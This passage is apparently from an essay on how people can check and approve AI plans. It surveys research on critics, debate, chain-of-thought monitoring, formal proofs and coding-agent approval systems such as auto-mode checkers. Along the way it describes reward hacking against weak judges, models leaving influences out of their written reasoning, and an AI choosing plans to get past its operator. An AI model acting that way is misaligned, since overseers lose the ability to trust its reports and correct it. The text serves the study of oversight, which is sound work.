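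This kind of training makes a stated claim easier to check, but it requires an answer key showing which claims are true. Plans have no answer key, and if people label the training examples instead, the verifier will learn to miss the same harms they do. The helpful prover will then learn to make plans with those harms more convincing.

### Critics that look for faults

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) also tested the kind of AI critic that Leike and Christiano recommend. People who saw a model's criticisms of an answer found more faults than people working alone, in about the same time. Most of the extra faults were minor, but the largest increase was in objections about coverage (what an answer had left out), which are the kind an operator needs.

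In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to check that an existing critic sometimes missed each one. The programmers recorded every bug, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

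In one example, a user asks for code that opens files only if they are in a folder called "safedir". The code checks whether the file's location begins with that name, so it would also open files in a folder called "safedir-private". CriticGPT flagged that people could get around the check by giving folders similar names. This comes close to an unanticipated consequence, since the user had asked for the restriction but may never have thought of that way around it.

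The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". They didn't tell the critic what to look for. When it reported a problem, another person read the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of these cases thought the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second reviewers working without a critic gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers, but that is also useful because it directs people to problems that a careful reader missed.

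AI critics, including CriticGPT, also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, and the critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, partly because they deleted some of its comments. They could run the code to check whether a reported bug was real. An operator who hears that a plan will delay ambulances can ask the ambulance service, but many objections to a plan will be harder to settle.

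A critic can even make the judge less careful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger AI with a weaker AI judge on code and logic puzzles. In three pairings, adding a critic reduced the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an operator should probably investigate an AI's objection rather than count it as a second opinion.

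### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, with a person as judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Early tests with human debaters were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, and found no benefit (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They then added a round of counter-arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Judges given quotations and five minutes with the text got 74.8% right, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments got 72.2%.

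Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection and got a very different result. AIs that could read the story debated before judges who could not, and a tool checked whether each quotation came from the text. Human judges got 60% right when they had only the question, 78% when they could question a single AI arguing for one answer, and 88% after a debate. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates, but less accurate when they heard only one side.

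The most likely reason for the difference is that Parrish's judges could look for the evidence themselves, whereas Khan's could get it only from the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same pattern with AI judges across nine sets of questions. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, though not as much as letting the judge read it. On questions in subjects such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all.

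This is fairly good news for plan approval, because an operator often lacks facts that the AI has. Kenton's team also tested a setup close to ordinary approval, in which one AI chose an answer and argued for it. The judge was just as convinced when the AI had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the AI was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

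More recent results with people are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge AI arguments on subjects they knew little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the subject. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no text hidden from the judges but presumably knew far more than they did. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate.

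| Study | What human judges could see besides the debate | Right without or before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Quotations, and the text for five minutes | 75% | 72% |
| Khan and colleagues | Only the question and two answers | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Only two statements about an unfamiliar subject | 41% | 58% |

Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, so 58% accuracy is still a poor basis for approving anything dangerous. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

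Debate also depends on truth being more persuasive than falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models arguing for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. When people had little confidence, true and false claims were equally persuasive. An operator hearing about a consequence for the first time will often have little confidence too. But the people in the study heard only one side, and hearing an opponent might still help.

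The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticise its own solutions before the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. In early versions, the criticisms grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. An operator relying on such a critic would refuse nearly every plan, including the good ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault.

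In all these experiments, the judge decides whether an answer or claim is correct. A debate about whether a plan should go ahead would be more open-ended, and an AI arguing against the pink paint would have good reason to mention ambulances. Such a debate is a promising way to bring up consequences nobody asked about, but these experiments are only indirect evidence that it would work, because their questions had known answers and quotations are much easier to verify than predictions.

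### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text may reveal what a model is doing. First, models often reason in writing even when they could manage without it. Second, a long enough calculation has to pass through the text, because in the usual design information moves through a network's layers in one direction and can return to the earlier layers only through the words the model has written.

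Models have written surprisingly frank things in their reasoning, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Reading this reasoning may be the most direct way for an operator to learn about a consequence that the AI predicted but left out of its report. An operator who never thought to ask about ambulances might read there that painting every car at once will block them, even if the finished plan mentions only the savings.

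How often reasoning contains what matters is a separate question. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that important influences on a model's answer can go unmentioned. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
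| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A reader could have learned about the hint from the answers alone in about a third of cases, and from the answers and reasoning together in 88%. But as with Cywiński and colleagues' planted secrets, the researchers knew what to look for, and an operator would not.

Some influences seem less likely to appear in an AI's written reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a test called MonitorBench, in which reasoning revealed less about a planted cue when the cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate steps. A plan's harm might be easy to miss for the same reason. If painting every car on one morning looks fastest, the AI may choose it without writing anything about traffic.

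Bad reasoning is also an unreliable sign of a bad answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on valid solutions to school maths problems gave invalid reasoning with 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. Asking a model to review reasoning can produce many false alarms. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own answers to 69 questions. It flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed an unacknowledged illogical step, but it also raised 40 false alarms.

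People may also struggle to read the reasoning. In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning as harder to follow than summaries or explanations of it. But a summary could omit the same things as the plan's report.

Korbak and colleagues warn that written reasoning could become less informative. Models trained mainly to get correct results may drift away from readable English, and new designs may let them reason without words. Training can also reward reasoning for looking good. If operators refused plans because of worrying reasoning and developers trained the AI on those refusals, the AI could learn to leave such reasoning out. Even now, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a plan is safe, since a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Way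 to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an AI to score how legible and complete reasoning is, which could show whether the reasoning is getting worse.

### Trying part of the plan first

Rehearsing a plan could reveal a consequence that neither the AI nor the operator had thought of, because the results do not depend on what the AI mentions. Rehearsal is easiest for software, since people can run code on copies of their files. In their study, He and colleagues ran plans in a simulation, but only to score them, not to help people decide whether to approve them.

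A simulation contains only what its designers put in it, so a model of the city's traffic that left out ambulances would not show them arriving late. A small trial in the real world avoids this problem but may miss harms that appear only at full scale. Painting the cars on one street would show whether the paint was poisonous, but the ambulances would probably take another road, so the trial would not show what happens when every road is blocked.

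## Plans that use concepts people do not have

Blocked ambulances are easy to overlook, but anyone who hears about them understands the problem at once. A more capable AI could propose a plan that relies on concepts its operator does not have. The operator might then be unable to understand what would happen, even from a complete and honest description.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. An AI is *strongly cognitively uncontainable* if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful.

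Using concepts people do not have is a stricter condition than being unpredictable. Nobody could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at least as well as it did, but its opponents could still see that they had lost. Whether a plan can meet the condition also depends on the subject. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Chemists know enough to be confident that no plan will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. People know far less about how human minds work, so a plan that relies on changing minds could surprise them much more.

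In the sketch, the householder knows neither why cold air comes out nor what else the machine does. These are separate problems. Around 1930, engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. The engineers knew why a refrigerator got cold, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. General anaesthetics are the opposite case. Doctors have used them since the 1840s without a full account of how they cause unconsciousness, but know a great deal about their side effects from watching patients.

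An operator's approval depends mainly on a plan's side effects. Operators could approve a plan without knowing why it works if they had good evidence about those effects. For anaesthetics, that evidence came from long use, but a new plan has no history of use. Not knowing how a plan works also makes its side effects harder to find. Someone who doesn't know that an air conditioner contains a gas will not ask where the gas goes when it leaks.

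### Taking a plan on faith

Yudkowsky gave two examples of this difficulty in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, who had proposed an AI that only reports its plans. In the first, Deep Blue tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If the player asks why, the answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position the machine has scored. In the second, an AI reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot verify for themselves that the amino acid chain will fold into that protein.

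Neither example quite involves an alien concept. A chess player can follow any single branch of the tree, but there are too many to follow them all. A laboratory could make the protein, measure its shape and test it on animals, which might also reveal side effects that nobody had predicted. People have substitutes for understanding in both cases, although a laboratory test is only useful if the plan allows for a small trial.

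In 2022 Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. It concerns "pivotal acts", which are actions large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that no AI output is both powerful enough for this and something people could make safe to use by checking it first:

1. People cannot already perform such an act, so the AI's plan must use something they don't know. At the very least, they don't know that this series of actions leads to the result they want.
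2. The actions take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand.
3. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results.

Yudkowsky seems to conclude too quickly that people can't learn concepts they don't already have. The householder could learn about pressure and temperature, test the claims on a small scale, and then understand the sketch. The conclusion also requires people to foresee every result, which nobody can do even for their own plans, as the refrigerant engineers showed. Yudkowsky adds that checking also couldn't provide a guarantee against a deceptive human as intelligent as the checker. His claim is therefore most convincing for an AI that chooses plans to get past the operator, or for an act so large that a single mistake couldn't be undone. It is weaker for an honest AI with a job that people can do in stages.

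In a 2018 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, Christiano said, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

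Whether refusing the design is worth the lost savings depends on what could go wrong. Suppose the design would save $1 billion compared with the best one that people understand, and has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so approval looks worthwhile. If the damage could reach $1 trillion, the expected damage is $10 billion and the operator should refuse. But an operator who can't follow the argument has little basis for the 1% estimate apart from the AI's record on other jobs.

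Operators who refuse plans they do not understand could lose less by asking for a clearer design, as Christiano has suggested for programs that do not obviously halt. This works well if the clearer design is nearly as good. Christiano worries more about competition. He thinks people could go slowly if they were free to opt out, but those who refuse opaque plans may fall behind those who approve them. A rule of refusing such plans may be safe while people follow it, but it may be hard to follow.

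### Valuing things that the AI's model may not contain

The eleventh-century householder lacks concepts that the plan uses. An AI might also lack a concept that its operator cares about. Matching the AI's concepts to the operator's is difficult, and Wentworth calls this difficulty the "pointers problem" in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. They want a friend to be happy, but they see only what looks like a smile and might be a grimace. They may also care about the happiness of people they will never meet. The things a person values are part of that person's picture of the world, and some of them may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it isn't clear what an AI should do for that person.

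In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. They give a low rank to worlds where news photographs show mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants to keep genocides out of the news.

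An obvious remedy is for the AI to describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those instead, which is very close to approving plans. In Wentworth's model, the person ranks an action *a* by

E[u(X), given a]

where X stands for everything they care about and u measures how good it is. The person calculates this average using their own picture of the world. Wentworth gives three reasons why the ranking can go wrong:

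- The person can't work out all of the action's effects.
- Their picture of the world may be inaccurate, so they would predict the wrong effects even with unlimited time to think.
- The action may have no place in their picture at all. A premodern thinker asked to approve genetic engineering has no genes in theirs.

Giving the person the AI's more accurate predictions would help with the first two problems, but those predictions may not be about what the person cares about. Suppose residents care whether their street remains a community. An AI might predict rents, noise and who will move away without anything in its model that corresponds to "community". The residents could get an excellent forecast and still not know whether their street will remain one. If the AI used the residents' own model of the world instead, it would have the right concept but might make worse predictions.

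One reader suggested that a very capable AI could find the matching concept from ordinary English words. Another doubted that the words would match, since an AI's idea of a "fusion power generator" might cover the efficient production of energy but leave out the safety features that a person takes for granted. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, pointed out that people often revise their ideas after discovering that something they value does not exist. He wants an AI to learn how people would endorse doing this, instead of having its designers impose a translation. This aim seems sensible, but an operator who has to approve a plan within hours may not have time to revise their understanding of the world.

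Chess programs provide some evidence about how far the two pictures differ. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts are represented inside it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its stronger play. The deeper layers might still hold those concepts in a form the method could not detect. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share more human concepts than a chess program does, but the chess results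 suggest that some concepts may be harder to find in the layers that matter most to a network's performance.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If an AI has a useful concept that people lack, people may be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. The researchers did not know in advance which concepts they were looking for:

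1. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a game. The researchers compared its preferred continuation with weaker ones, and searched for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger in the preferred continuation at every step.
2. They used positions showing each pattern to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and tested it on new positions of the same kind. Filtering for concepts that could be taught in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.
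3. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder, because patterns from human games could account for those concepts too well. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.
4. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

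In symbols, a concept is a list of numbers v. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of the better and worse continuations, v must satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Among the lists that meet this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to keep the concept simple.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying | Puzzles solved after studying |
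|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a wasted move. AlphaZero could then profitably give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade players normally avoid. The grandmaster said that another move based on the same concept was useful but that part of the plan behind it was "not natural".

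The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. These scores are encouraging, but four people are too few to establish much, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that studying the answers may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The study is also weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that a weaker program could not learn.

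Chess also lacks the difficulty that matters most for approval, which is that a plan may have side effects nobody anticipated. The board shows every effect of a move, and a player wants only to win, or at least to draw. A grandmaster who learns why a manoeuvre works does not have to check whether it damages something outside the game, such as the ozone layer. The grandmasters also learned from several examples with known answers, whereas an operator may have to judge a plan that nobody has tried before.

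Other attempts to learn from machines have had mixed results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after studying the creative moves of superhuman programs. But *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that a language model's explanations were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing informative examples. The researchers had participants practise on electrical circuits and tested whether they could use the strategy on related problems.

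*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging an AI's explanation by whether people can then solve problems or make predictions that they could not before. An operator deciding whether to approve a plan could use a similar test and try to predict what the plan would do under slightly different conditions, such as if the paint took two days to dry. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to delay approval. An operator who predicted correctly would have shown that they understood how the plan works, but they might still have missed one of its effects.

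### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because existing chess vocabulary did not fit the concepts they had found. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts because they think familiar labels mislead people. Researchers who call something in a network "sentiment" because it resembles sentiment may assume that it matches the human idea in ways they haven't checked.

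Hewitt and colleagues agree with the objection that a long enough description in ordinary language might do the same job as a short word, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. A short word also combines easily with others, as in "houseboat". They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines exceed human abilities, contrary to the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway.

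Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one small trial, they taught Google's Gemma model a word for varied answers. Gemma normally answered 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, but its answers varied much more with the new word. That trial taught the model a human concept. To learn one of the model's own concepts, they trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* this new kind of "good", Gemma refused to provide one, which was consistent with the low ratings it tended to give refusals.

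Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger trial in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple qualities, such as brevity and flattery, and asked the model what each word meant. They tested the descriptions by putting them in place of the new words and checking whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples, and the model's longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way.

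Some descriptions worked on AI models without making sense to people. Gemma, which had been trained on a new word for a single-sentence answer, gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. A person would be unlikely to guess that "lack" meant brevity. Two AIs could therefore agree on a description of a plan that their operator would misread, even if neither was trying to hide anything.

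These trials mostly used qualities that people already understand, so they are weak evidence that people can learn a completely unfamiliar concept from a new word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, calls concepts without a natural human description underexplored. Even a new word would only give people a way to refer to such a concept. If an AI reported that its plan would double the amount of "blorp" in a city, the operator would still have to learn what blorp is and then work out whether they mind having more of it.

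### Accepting a proof that nobody has understood

In mathematics, people have accepted an AI's work without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He released the proof as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the paper version is about 60,000 pages long and Alpöge did not publish it. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

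Some scholars think this misses the purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. DeMillo and Lipton, in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), likewise object to separating solving from understanding. Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. These are serious objections about what mathematics is for, but they don't make the Riemann hypothesis any less proved. They may apply more strongly to plans, because a true theorem does no harm if nobody understands its proof, but someone who understands a plan may notice a danger that nobody asked about.

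People can accept a proof they haven't read because they only need to understand the statement it proves. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check doesn't establish that the statement is the one its writer meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers and rules out solutions to

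aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. An expert would spot this quickly. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. About 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

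An operator might hope for a similar check on a plan. The statement to prove would be:

*for every consequence x of this plan, x is acceptable*

Lean could not check whether a plan's consequences are acceptable until somebody defined "consequence" and "acceptable". A definition of "acceptable" would have to specify everything people care about, and human approval was supposed to make that specification unnecessary. Defining "consequence" would require a mathematical model of the world, and the proof, like a simulation, would cover only what the model contained.

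Narrower guarantees are possible. A computer could check a proof that a program never deletes anything outside one folder, and the operator wouldn't need to understand the proof. But as with testing a backup, somebody has to anticipate the risk first.

A mistake in a safety statement may also be harder to notice than a mistake in a theorem. According to Xena, the code's proof of the statement about finite simple groups is the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The theorem is that a list of these groups is complete, so an error in defining one of them would probably make the theorem false, and the proof would fail. Leaving a harm out of a safety statement instead makes the statement easier to prove, because it rules out less.

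## How approval works in deployed systems

An operator who works with the same AI every day gets used to it being right. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* predicts that this can make a fairly reliable machine more dangerous than a less reliable one. If a robotic car makes the right decision 99% of the time, its driver has to grab the wheel every day and so stays alert. If it is right 100% of the time, the driver can safely relax. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in on only one day in a hundred, so watching the road feels unrewarding, the driver's skills get rusty, and after a couple of months the car crashes.

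The number of crashes depends on how often the car errs and what share of its errors the driver misses. Suppose a 99% reliable car makes one dangerous mistake a day and its alert driver misses one in 1,000, so it crashes every 1,000 days. A 99.99% reliable car makes a mistake every 100 days, but if its bored driver misses half of them, it crashes every 200 days. The better car is more dangerous only because the driver's miss rate rose 500-fold while the car's errors fell 100-fold. So evidence that people grow careless as a system becomes more reliable doesn't by itself show that the system becomes more dangerous.

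### What users of a coding agent approve

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

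Many permission requests never reach the user. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Users treated whole plans very differently, rejecting 39% of the ones Claude Code showed them. This is encouraging for plan approval because it shows that people don't approve plans automatically. But Anthropic does not give the users' reasons, and a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, without noticing any harm it could cause.

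A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people check requests carefully. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would approve too. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 290 others for ordinary reasons, while a careless user might refuse only 1 of the 10, plus 299 others. Both would approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, one needs to know what share of the dangerous requests each refuses.

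Ordinary logs can't provide that figure because they record a click but not whether the request was harmful. They also can't show what a refused plan would have done, and they omit harm that nobody traced to the agent. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it.

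The testers also grew complacent. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This hardly amounts to a valley, because people who already miss most errors can't get much worse. The testers' miss rate rose from 83% to 95%, so an agent that produced 13% fewer dangerous commands would make up for the decline.

The 13.6% is probably too low for someone working on a system they care about, because the testers were in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product before changing the default. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and the harm from unanticipated consequences is often much less obvious.

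### Letting another AI do the approving

The new default, called auto mode, has a separate AI model check the agent's riskier actions before they run. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had stopped only 6 of the 116 it let through, so if they had reviewed only the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught about 5% of them.

Results from real use are similar but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also unusual, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

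Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the checking model's input because they could lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also found that including the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the checking model worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A human operator who reads a plan relies on this kind of explanation.

In an earlier test on 52 such actions from real sessions, the checker missed 17%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

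Cursor, another maker of coding software, has moved in the same direction. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Cursor's checking model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking anyone. About 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Cursor has not published how often its users approved requests before this change, so its experience can't confirm Anthropic's figure.

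### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

Medicine has a longer record of people clicking past warnings, and researchers have later judged whether those decisions were right. Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact, and doctors can override the warning. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

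In 2014 Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts from outpatient clinics. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and when the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged 53% appropriate. The average hides an enormous difference between kinds of warning:

| Warning about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
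| A dose or drug unsuited to the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69% |

The last column multiplies the share of warnings that doctors overrode by the share of those overrides that were inappropriate. Doctors overrode the two kinds of warning almost equally often, so nobody could have learned from the override rates that nearly all the overrides were appropriate for one kind and nearly all were inappropriate for the other.

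A doctor reviewing a drug warning also has an easier job than an operator reviewing an AI's command, because the warning names a specific harm that the software has already predicted. A request to run a command usually shows only the command. But doctors see many irrelevant warnings, so they have good reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant too. Operators would probably develop the same habit if an AI reported every side effect of its plans.

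### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. This rises to over 40% among experienced users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

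Users seem to be switching from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in, rather than becoming complacent. Some of the increase in interruptions may replace refusals, since a user who gets no approval requests can only refuse an action by interrupting. Anthropic also notes that some people may just be changing a default they never liked. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which could mean that they trusted it more or that it needed less help.

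Interrupting works well when a mistake unfolds slowly and someone is watching. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but stopping it after it has deleted a database is too late. Switching from prior approval to interruption therefore removes the check that matters for irreversible actions.

### Reading a plan for a 27-hour task

Operators also have more to read as agents take on longer jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, defines an agent's 50% *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for a task that the agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 this horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable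 answers, and that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

If a plan has one step for every ten minutes of human work, a 27-hour task has 162 steps. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the fullest approval screen took a median of 39 seconds per request. At that speed, an operator would need an hour and 45 minutes to read the plan once. The agent may work much faster than a person, so checking could easily become the slowest part of the job.

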